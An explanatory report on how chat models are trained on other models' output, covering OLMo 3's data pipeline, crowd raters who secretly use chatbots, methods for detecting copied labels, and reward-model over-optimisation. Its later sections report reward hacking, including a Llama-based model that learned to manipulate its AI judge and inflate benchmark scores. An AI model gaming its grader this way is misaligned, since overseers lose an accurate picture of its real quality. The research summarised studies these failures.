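# Chat models trained on the output of chat models: how the chain works and how good the result is

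## How a chat model is made and where other models' text enters

A chat model is a program that answers questions and carries out instructions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Each began as a language model, a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues, and was then trained further so that its predictions read like a helpful assistant's replies. To train the first chat models, companies paid people to write the answers an ideal assistant would give and to judge which of two answers was better. Developers later found that an existing chat model could supply both the answers and the judgements for much less money, and some of the people who still do rating work now consult chatbots themselves. A new chat model therefore learns from people through a growing chain of older models.

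### The stages of training

Training begins with prediction. The developer collects a very large body of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the network gives each possible next token a probability. If the text so far is x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ and the token that really follows is xₜ, training adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) to lower

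−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the network gave the true continuation a high probability. After some trillions of tokens the result is a base model. It holds a great deal of knowledge and will continue anything, a recipe or a quarrel on a forum, but it has no settled habit of answering. A question may well get five more questions in return, because lists of questions are common on the web.

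Post-training is everything that turns a base model into a chat model. It usually starts with demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types), written by a person or a model. The network still learns to predict the next token with the same arithmetic, but the text is now an answer in an assistant's voice, so answers of that kind become more probable. Engineers call this step supervised fine-tuning. When the demonstrations come from another model, that model is the teacher, the one in training is the student, and the procedure is called imitation. Many people call it distillation instead, especially if the student also gets the teacher's probabilities for each word. In plain imitation, every demonstration counts as the right answer, so the training doesn't distinguish better answers from worse ones.

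Preference labels supply the missing comparison. A rater (here, a person paid to write demonstrations or judge answers) picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Judging is quicker than writing, and many people can recognise good code that they could not have written. But later stages of training need judgements on far more answers than raters could provide, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on the labels so that it can give any answer a score that predicts what a rater would have chosen. They can also use an ordinary chat model as an AI judge to compare or grade the answers. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

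In reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One common recent version takes a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the average of the group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G).

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0, so the average is 0.25, and Aᵢ is +0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The scores can come from a reward model or an AI judge. If they come from an objective check, such as running code or comparing a number with the known solution, the signal is called a verifiable reward.

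### How the assistant got its character

None of these methods determines what the assistant should be like. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made an early proposal that it should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". They chose these words because they were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what one would want from an assistant. They also acknowledged that the criteria were ambiguous and would conflict, for example when a user asks for help with something harmful. They created a first version of this assistant by prompting, which meant putting text before the user's question to establish the assistant's role. On their own tests of choosing the better response, prompting alone raised accuracy and made it increase faster with model size.

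OpenAI hired 40 raters to play the part for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Many later models would build on the work of this small group. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical study of such systems, reports that OpenAI recruited the raters through Upwork and Scale AI, trained them, gave them detailed written instructions for each task and stayed in close touch throughout. They worked on prompts that customers had sent to an earlier GPT-3 model. Another group joined later to evaluate the finished models.

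Anthropic trained an assistant on human feedback in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers worried that their techniques might align models only "on the surface". They had some evidence for this, since the gender bias of the trained assistants correlated very strongly with that of the underlying language models. Raters' feedback changes how a model answers, but much of the content of its answers comes from earlier training.

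The next step was to do without the raters, at least for demonstrations. *Self-Instruct* (2022) explains that human demonstrations are hard to get in bulk because thinking up new tasks takes creativity and writing the solutions takes expertise. The method starts from 175 hand-written instructions, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), which extends the technique. A base model proposes further tasks and writes answers to them, the researchers' filters discard the poor and repetitive ones, and the rest join the pool used to start the next round. The same model then trains on the collection, so no chat model is involved.

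Alpaca used a stronger model to generate its training data. Stanford CRFM (2023), the university's centre for research on foundation models, named two obstacles for an academic lab, getting a strong base model and getting good instruction data. Meta's newly released LLaMA provided the base model. For the data, the team had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the InstructGPT line, generate 52,000 demonstrations. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, put the cost of reproducing the model at under $600 and, after a preliminary evaluation on single exchanges, judged its behaviour qualitatively similar to that of text-davinci-003. The team considered Alpaca unfit for general use because it lacked adequate safety measures. Within weeks, researchers at Berkeley and other universities released Vicuna. They trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a sharing site,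 so the questions came from real people and the answers from ChatGPT.

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *the void* (2025) that the assistant began as a fictional character, which later models copied from the first models to play it. One reader on the forum LessWrong took the essay's main point to be that this character was highly underspecified at first, and that whatever people said about language models then filled in part of it. If that is right, public talk about AI helps shape AI itself. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum agreed with nearly all of the essay, but not that talk of future alignment problems (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) has a substantial effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) has since defended the claim that talk about AI causes such problems by becoming self-fulfilling. The essay is an interpretation rather than a measurement, but its claim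 about copying is easy to verify, because Alpaca's 52,000 answers are an example of it.

### A documented case: OLMo 3

Most developers release at most the finished model, so outsiders cannot measure how much of its training text came from other models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, also publishes the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one of the institute's model families, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The table covers Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

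| Stage | Source text or prompts | Answers or new text | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, up to 5.9 trillion tokens | Web pages (76%), academic PDFs (14%), code, mathematics, encyclopaedias | None added | A quality classifier with chat-model answers among its good examples |
| Midtraining, 100 billion tokens | Web pages, PDFs, code, Reddit threads, Wikipedia, mathematics problems | Qwen3, Qwen2.5 32B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and others | Python checks for some problems |
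| Long documents, 50 or 100 billion tokens | Academic PDFs, plus midtraining text | Exercises from OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | None |
| Demonstrations, about 2.3 million | Chatbot users' messages, public problem sets, model-written prompts | Mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | Code tests from GPT-4.1, programs that check constraints |
| Preference pairs, 200,000 | A similar pool of prompts | Preferred: Qwen3 32B. Rejected: Qwen3 0.6B | None: the larger model wins by rule |
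| Reinforcement learning, about 105,000 prompts | Mathematics, code, precise instructions, chat | The model in training | Answer checks, code tests, constraint checks; Qwen3 32B for chat |

The text in the first row is mostly human writing, but some of it must be model-written, since the web crawl runs to the end of December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. Chat models also affect which human writing is used, because a page has a better chance of getting in if it resembles a chatbot's answer. To sort web pages by quality, the developers trained a small classifier on four collections of good text. One was ELI5, in which Reddit users explain things to one another. The other three, OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat, consist largely of exchanges with chat models. The classifier's scores helped decide how often a page would appear in training. Ettinger and colleagues give an illustrative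 curve in which the bottom 40% of pages drop out and the top 5% appear seven times.

Midtraining is a short second phase of text prediction on richer material, most of which is synthetic, meaning that a model produced it. The rows that the developers label synthetic add up to about 57.5% of the tokens. Five of those percentage points are Flan, which people made by putting existing test questions into templates, so the share that models wrote or rewrote is closer to half. Much of that share is based on human writing. GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and Qwen3 rewrote mathematics pages from the web. The developers already had a strong synthetic mathematics dataset, but Llama models had generated it and its licence carried restrictions, so they had Qwen3 make a new one.

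The 7B model's mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 over midtraining, and smaller trials suggest that the synthetic text was one cause. For one dataset, the developers generated 100 variants of each of 7,500 training problems from the MATH benchmark, along with solutions and discussions. Training on a half-and-half mix of this data and web text raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. The developers also tried five kinds of synthetic text from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection, but four did worse than natural web pages, and they kept only the question-and-answer pairs.

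In post-training, nearly all the human-written text is in the prompts. Many chat prompts are messages that real users sent to a chatbot, but the answers come from DeepSeek R1. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, supplied most of the answers in mathematics, code and science. The developers then chose which outputs to keep, a step called curation. They ran the code, dropped incomplete reasoning, and removed answers that mentioned other AI developers or whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values, presumably because they had found such answers in the data.

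For the preference stage, the developers took one answer to each prompt from Qwen3 32B and another from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and labelled the first as better without having a person or an AI judge compare the two. This is a safe assumption on average, since the models scored 83.2 and 35.1 on the developers' tests, but it was not checked for individual pairs. The developers included bad answers on purpose because training on good ones alone had stopped helping. More training to imitate Qwen3 32B lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the contrast between the two sets of answers raised it from 70.3 to 72.9.

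Reinforcement learning relies mainly on verifiable rewards, but Qwen3 32B grades the answers to chat prompts, about a fifth of all prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. For some of these prompts it had a reference answer to compare with. Domain experts had written some of the references for examinations, and GPT-4.1 had extracted others from older training data. Some of the checks on code also depend on a model, which wrote both the solutions and the tests for several of the coding datasets. The developers kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests and deleted the tests it failed, so a mistake shared by the solution and the tests would survive.

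So nobody was paid to write an answer or choose between two answers for OLMo 3 Think's post-training, except perhaps for 290 examples about the model's own identity. The human contribution was the prompts, the expert reference answers, and the researchers' choices of data and impressions of the results.

### The four points of entry

Model output enters a new chat model's training as web text, demonstrations, preference labels and grades, and each form passes on something different. Most model output on the web is unlabeled. *llms roleplay characters*, a post that explains to lay readers how chat models get their personalities, is an exception because it opens with a notice that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its sample texts. A crawler will still collect the post, and some future base model will learn from Claude's sentences what a chat model is like.

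Demonstrations transmit the most from teacher to student, because the student trains on every word of the teacher's answer, including its mannerisms. They can also be reused to train other models. *Alignment Pretraining* trained its own models with the recipe for OLMo 3's Instruct version, the one without written-out reasoning, using its 2.1 million demonstrations and 150,000 preference pairs. The demonstrations include 227,579 examples of tool use, some of which the OLMo developers had made with GPT-4.1-mini.

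A preference label contains much less information, only which of two answers is better, although a model may have written those answers. Grading doesn't have to introduce any text from another model. The student writes its own answers and receives only a number from the judge for each one. Over thousands of prompts, these numbers convey the judge's preferences.

The question for the rest of this report is whether quality can grow along such a chain, or whether each model can at best pass on what it received. Apparent quality is how good an answer looks to a rater or an AI judge, and real quality is how good it is by a standard that does not depend on how it looks. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did in OLMo 3. After the first release, its developers continued the reinforcement learning of the 32B model for another three weeks. Its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition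 with checkable answers, rose from 72.5 to 78.1, well above the 70.9 of Qwen3 32B, which had supplied its preferred answers and graded its chat. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it remained about ten points behind Qwen3 32B. Its score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares chat answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1 over the same three weeks of training.

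## Human raters who use chatbots to do their rating

OLMo 3 Think needed almost no paid raters, but other developers still hire them in large numbers. Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that projects for OpenAI can involve more than ten thousand contractors. OpenAI wants human judgement, but a contractor who asks a chatbot for the answer submits a model's judgement instead. Some help from models is part of the job, though, as it was when ChatGPT began.

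When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it explained that its trainers had written conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with "model-written suggestions" to help them compose the replies. So a model may have phrased parts of ChatGPT's human demonstrations. The trainers also ranked several answers to the same message to produce the preference labels, but OpenAI mentioned no such help with the ranking. It said the trainers were biased toward longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and that this was one reason ChatGPT was so wordy.

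Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, also let their raters consult search engines and chat models when labelling preferences, but the raters had to make the final judgement themselves.

### Help that the rules forbid

Undeclared help is harder to study because the people who use it have a reason to hide it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how common it is among crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words. They chose this task partly because it is tedious for a person and easy for ChatGPT. Forty-four workers delivered 46 usable summaries.

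General-purpose detectors weren't good enough to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. GPTZero, a popular one, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained a classifier for this task, using 128 summaries that people wrote for a 2019 study and 320 that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. It was right on 99% of examples held back from training, and on 97% when the abstracts were also new to it.

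The estimate of how many of the 46 new summaries came from a model depends on the probability threshold used with the classifier. Counting every summary with a probability above 50% gives 21, or 46% (95% confidence interval 31 to 61%). Counting only those with a probability of at least 98% gives 15, or 33% (interval 20 to 45%). The researchers had also logged keystrokes, which were not used in the classification. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. Pasting alone is weak evidence of model use, because many workers pasted pieces of the abstract. But 13 of the pasted summaries had hardly any text in common with the abstract, and the classifier labeled ten of those as written by a model.

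In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated the rate at around 30% when workers got no instructions about chatbots. According to the published version, this part of the work tested 161 people on Prolific, another crowd-work platform. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. The summaries made with models were good but more alike. These results date from ChatGPT's first year and concern summaries, so they don't show how often raters today use a chatbot to choose a preference label, which takes one click and offers much less work to save.

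Press reports are the only evidence about the people who train chat models now. One contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time" and that it is "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted using it and showed him what they said was their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

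Cox also obtained the rules for reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and machine translation. The rules also ban AI detectors as unreliable. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and work that comes back very fast, and they are supposed to judge the overall pattern rather than rely on a single clue. If they suspect someone, they must not tell that person why, since this would make the next attempt easier to hide.

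Raters may find it easy to hide their chatbot use. In interviews with New Scientist, retold by HuffPost Greece, a trainer using the name "Alice" said that every company she had worked for had clear rules and tried to enforce them, but that only the most careless people get caught. The others, she said, tell the chatbot to avoid its usual habits. She felt no guilt and said that companies that want good data should offer good contracts. Another interviewee, "Bob", had broken the rules himself before his employer promoted him to a job catching others. His team used a tool that took screenshots at random moments, and some workers gave themselves away with an open ChatGPT tab or the name of a folder on their desktop. He said management's attitude ranged from mild tolerance to outright prohibition.

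The third trainer, "Carol", first used a model to check her finished work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. After that it became easier to run everything through a model. She now has one model write the scenario for a task and another produce the files that go with it. Her story has no obvious point at which help turned into replacement, and a blanket ban on models would treat checking finished work the same as generating it.

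These accounts come from a few workers and don't measure how common the practice is. Cox's source said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean one in a hundred or one in five. Dismissal counts also leave out everyone who wasn't caught. Labels that people give without a chatbot can also be unreliable. A fourth contractor told Cox that they chose answers at random, or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training.

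Both articles mention model collapse, the decline of models that train repeatedly on other models' output. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that this is the worst case and probably isn't happening in practice. A copied label can do harm well before models collapse, even if the chatbot is a better judge than the rater who copied it.

### Why better raters can make a worse panel

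Developers often ask several raters the same question and go with the majority. Suppose that three raters choose between two answers, that each is right 75% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.844.

The panel is right 84.4% of the time, although each of its three members is right only 75% of the time. If all three paste the answer of one chat model that is right 80% of the time, each rater improves by five percentage points, but the panel's accuracy falls to 80%, because the raters now make the same mistakes and can't outvote one another's errors.

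It is worth working out the cases in between. The table assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the people's.

| Raters who paste the model's answer | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 43.8% | 96.4% |
| One | 86.3% | 46.3% | 97.3% |
| Two | 80.0% | 65.0% | 92.3% |
| Three | 80.0% | 100% | 80.0% |

A single copier helps, since she replaces a 75% judgement with an 80% one that is still independent of her colleagues'. Two copiers do harm, because they always agree and so outvote the third rater. Copying also makes the votes less informative, as the last two columns show. With independent raters, a unanimous vote is a good sign, and split votes show which questions need a second look. When everybody copies, every vote is unanimous and a fifth of them are wrong.

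If a model were right more than 84.4% of the time, labels copied from it would be better than those from the panel of unaided raters. But the developer could have got the same labels more cheaply by asking the model directly, as Veselovsky and colleagues point out, and would have known where they came from. Panels of real raters are also less accurate than the formula predicts. If most of the raters favor long answers, as OpenAI's trainers did, their mistakes are not independent and a majority vote removes fewer of them.

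The example assumes that people take the model's answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested whether people do so when the answer is only a suggestion. They recruited 410 crowd workers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. The workers read excerpts from community conversations, mostly about vaccine decisions in New York during the pandemic, and marked the themes in each, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without help. The others saw labels from GPT-4 as a list of suggested tags, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or already highlighted in the form.

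When people worked alone, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When they could see the suggestions, that rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. The share of cases in which all five people agreed on a suggested label rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Researchers normally treat such agreement as evidence that labels are reliable, but here much of it came from showing everyone the same suggestion.

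Suggestions from GPT-4 didn't save the workers time. Those who had them spent between 66 and 79 seconds on an excerpt, compared with 54 for those who didn't, although some of the difference may have come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. They passed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group, so they hadn't just stopped reading.

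Labels from workers who saw the list of suggestions would have changed what an analyst learned from the conversations. These workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 19 of the 200 New York excerpts, which put it level with the second most common personal motive for getting vaccinated. Unaided workers found it in only 4, which made it the rarest.

The assisted labels also inflated the model's score. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses themes or reports ones that aren't there. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided majority and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions, though its own labels were the same in both tests. When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B supplied the suggestions, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A developer who tests a chat model against raters who have consulted that model will get a similarly inflated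 score.

This doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The themes are a matter of interpretation, unaided workers often disagreed among themselves, and some workers may have accepted a suggestion because it pointed out something they had missed. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that specialists might resist suggestions better than crowd workers do. But the experiment shows that five people who have seen the same suggestion no longer supply five independent opinions, which the calculation above requires.

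### Finding copied labels without an answer key

A preference label contains no prose, so a reviewer can't detect a chatbot's work from its phrasing or punctuation. There is usually no answer key to check the label against either. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) looks for copying in the pattern of agreement between raters.

Their starting point is an older family of methods called peer prediction, which gives a rater credit for agreeing with others on the same question more often than chance would explain. Chatbots spoil this, because raters who copy the same model agree with one another splendidly. So the developer first asks a model the same questions. The method then sorts the questions by the model's answer and looks for agreement within each group. For two raters i and j, and questions on which the model gave the answer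 z, the score of a two-way choice comes down to

P(i and j match on the same question | z) − P(i and j match on two different questions | z),

averaged over the values of z.

The method rewards only the agreement between raters that the model's answer can't explain. Suppose the model preferred answer A in 100 comparisons, and two careful raters preferred B in 30 of them, the same 30 for simplicity. The two raters always match on the same question. One rater's choice on one question matches the other's choice on a different question with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so their score is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. A rater who copies the model always chooses A. She matches a careful rater 70% of the time whether the questions are the same or different, which gives a score of zero. Two copiers match 100% of the time in both cases, so they also get zero.

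The score's guarantee depends on how much information remains in copied answers after accounting for the developer's own sample from the model. If none remained, so that copied answers were unrelated to the truth and to each other, the score would expose any kind of cheating, up to a small error. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition with five models and found that it generally fails, because two runs of even the same model still have something in common. When the developer sampled the same model that the cheaters used, though, two people's answers were still more strongly correlated with each other than a copier's were with a person's or another copier's. This weaker condition is enough to catch raters who copy or guess on some questions without forming a view, but not someone who reads both answers, consults a model and blends its opinion with their own, as a rater who began like Carol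 might.

No dataset records which raters cheated, so Zhang and colleagues simulated cheating. They took existing labels, assumed that these were honest, and replaced some of the raters with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common answer. They report the result as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real rater scores above a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On 10,461 comparisons between chat answers, their method reached 0.85 and the best of the older methods 0.70. In the worst tenth of the mixtures of cheaters they tried, their method still reached about 0.77, while the older ones fell to 0.45 or below, which means they ranked cheaters above honest raters more often than not. On social media comments, the advantage was small (0.85 against 0.84 for hateful comments, for example).

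An AUC of 0.85 is useful for judging a whole dataset but a poor basis for dismissing an individual rater. Some of the real raters scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they were given harder questions or had also cheated. The older methods do well when there are few copiers or when each uses a different model. The whole approach also takes people as the standard, so if models became much better judges than people, it could reward raters for mistakes they share.

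### When help improves the labels

Liu and colleagues have the best evidence for letting raters use models. They built a collection of preference pairs to train Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models, and compared three ways for people to check the pairs. They started from a reward model that averaged 71.0 on benchmarks that test whether it picks the better answer. When the raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, the new labels raised the score by 0.4 points. When they also saw a language model's notes on the type of task, how subjective it was and what a good answer would need, the gain was 1.1 points. The gain was 3.2 points with the full protocol, which also let raters use search engines and chat models.

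The protocol required raters to use a search engine for factual questions. For code, they had a model run the program and check the result. They could also consult models that specialise in mathematics or programming. The benefit is therefore easiest to explain for questions with something to look up or run, but the reported score is an average over many kinds of task and combines the effect of the search engines with that of the models. It also measures the reward models trained on the labels, and only indirectly whether the labels were right. The three groups of pairs themselves differed by up to 0.6 points when used for training, so the 0.4 points from unaided raters could be noise, but the 3.2 points are too large for that.

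The results are compatible with those of Schroeder and colleagues, whose workers received a finished answer to a question of interpretation and had no way to test it. The Skywork raters could use a model to find out whether a program ran, which gave them information that neither they nor the model had at the start. A rater who asks the same model which answer is better, and clicks accordingly, adds no such information.

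Liu and colleagues also tried filtering the pairs with language models alone. This improved the score by 0.1 points, which they say may be chance, whereas human checking in the same experiment improved it by 2.3. The models did better when their prompts included similar pairs that people had already labelled, and the team used this method to extend the work to 26 million pairs, far more than people could have checked.

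## Reward models and AI judges as stand-ins for the raters

The reward model has to turn a limited stock of preference labels into a rule for scoring answers that no rater has seen.

### From labels to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It gives every answer a number r and assumes that a rater's choice depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

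P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 0.73. A two-point lead raises it to 0.88, and equal scores make it 0.5. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because only the difference between scores matters. Training adjusts the network to lower −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the rater made. With A one point ahead, −log P is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if she chose B, so a surprising choice changes the network more. If three in four raters prefer A, the lead that fits best is log 3, or about 1.1 points.

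The chat model then trains to raise its score, with a penalty for moving away from where it started. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the quantity to be maximised in its usual form:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability of that answer under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. Suppose training has made an answer 20 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points. The average of this logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far the model has moved. Developers add the penalty because the raters judged answers from the starting model or a similar one, and the new model's answers resemble those less the further it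 moves.

### How errors travel

The raters stand in for the users, the reward model stands in for the raters, and an AI judge may have supplied some of the labels. Suppose that each link agrees with the previous one 80% of the time and that the mistakes are independent. With only two options, two mistakes cancel, so agreement with the original standard after two links is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

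After three links it is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608, and after five it is 0.54, hardly better than chance.

A reward model can be more accurate than any of the people whose labels trained it. It fits a single set of scores to the labels of many raters, so their random mistakes cancel, as in a majority vote. If 101 independent raters are each right 66.4% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. Nobody buys 101 labels for one pair of responses, but labels on similar pairs have much the same effect.

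Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much random error such training tolerates. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of truth and trained much smaller reward models on its choices. In one version, they added noise that reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The small models still improved with more labels along the same type of curve, although the results scattered more around it.

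Errors that raters share, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, don't cancel out, and more labels only reinforce them in the reward model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2025 survey, describes how users' preference for long answers passes into reward models this way. A reward model can also pick up a pattern that nobody intended. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The chat model began to apologise persistently, its scores went up, and the training run collapsed.

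### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of what happens when a model trains too hard against an imperfect score. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which went to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a chat model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model, which they never trained against directly.

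They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which leaves the chat model unchanged, generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

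reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets the damage that builds up with distance. (This β is unrelated to the penalty's β.) If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n would peak at 1.25 when d reached 2.5, and the whole gain would be gone by d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

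Gold scores peaked higher with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more labels. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger chat model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. At any given distance, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

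These curves also show that independent, normally distributed noise can't be the whole problem. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus such noise, and the gold score and the noise have equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for luck, so each point gained on the proxy raises the gold score by only half a point on average. The gold score would keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so either the noise was far from normally distributed or the proxies had systematic errors that the chat model learned to exploit.

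Leaving out the reward model, as DPO does, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods and measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results too, with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between distance and quality but didn't stop quality from declining.

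Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the highest gold score that a developer can reach grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, as they did, multiplies the labels by 500 and √(log M) by only 1.4. The reason is that optimisation amounts to picking the best from a crowd. The tallest of N people gets taller as N grows, but ever more slowly. In their model the gain can't exceed

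σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels, since a larger allowance brings no further gain and invites over-optimisation. For the smallest reward model a curve in log M fitted almost as well (it explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%), so the exact form is open. Growth in proportion to M, which explained 57%, is not a serious candidate.

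### Whether bigger or reasoning judges help

Reward models have become far larger since 2022, and many are now chat models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) found that a reward model's error on held-out comparisons falls predictably as size and computing power increase. That result was measured on a fixed test, whereas in training the answers change in response to the judge.

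Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model design with recent models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3, on its scores. Among judges that gave a score straight away, larger ones delayed the turning point and raised the peak. But every chat model trained with these judges had over-optimised badly by the end of training, even with the largest judge, which had 14 billion parameters. By then, most of the chat models had earned the maximum score from the judge that trained them.

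With reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept climbing and the turning point seemed to vanish. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that one of the chat models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to manipulate its judge instead of doing what the user asked. The same tricks worked on the gold judge and on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared the answers. The model scored 89.6% there in creative writing, just above DeepSeek R1. In any experiment of this design, then, a rising gold score is good evidence of better answers only if the gold judge can't be fooled.

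*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result for short stories, using a gold judge trained on Reddit votes. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately trained the model that the gold judge rated higher. A judge could also become a worse trainer as its test accuracy rose. One reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the earlier version trained the better model.

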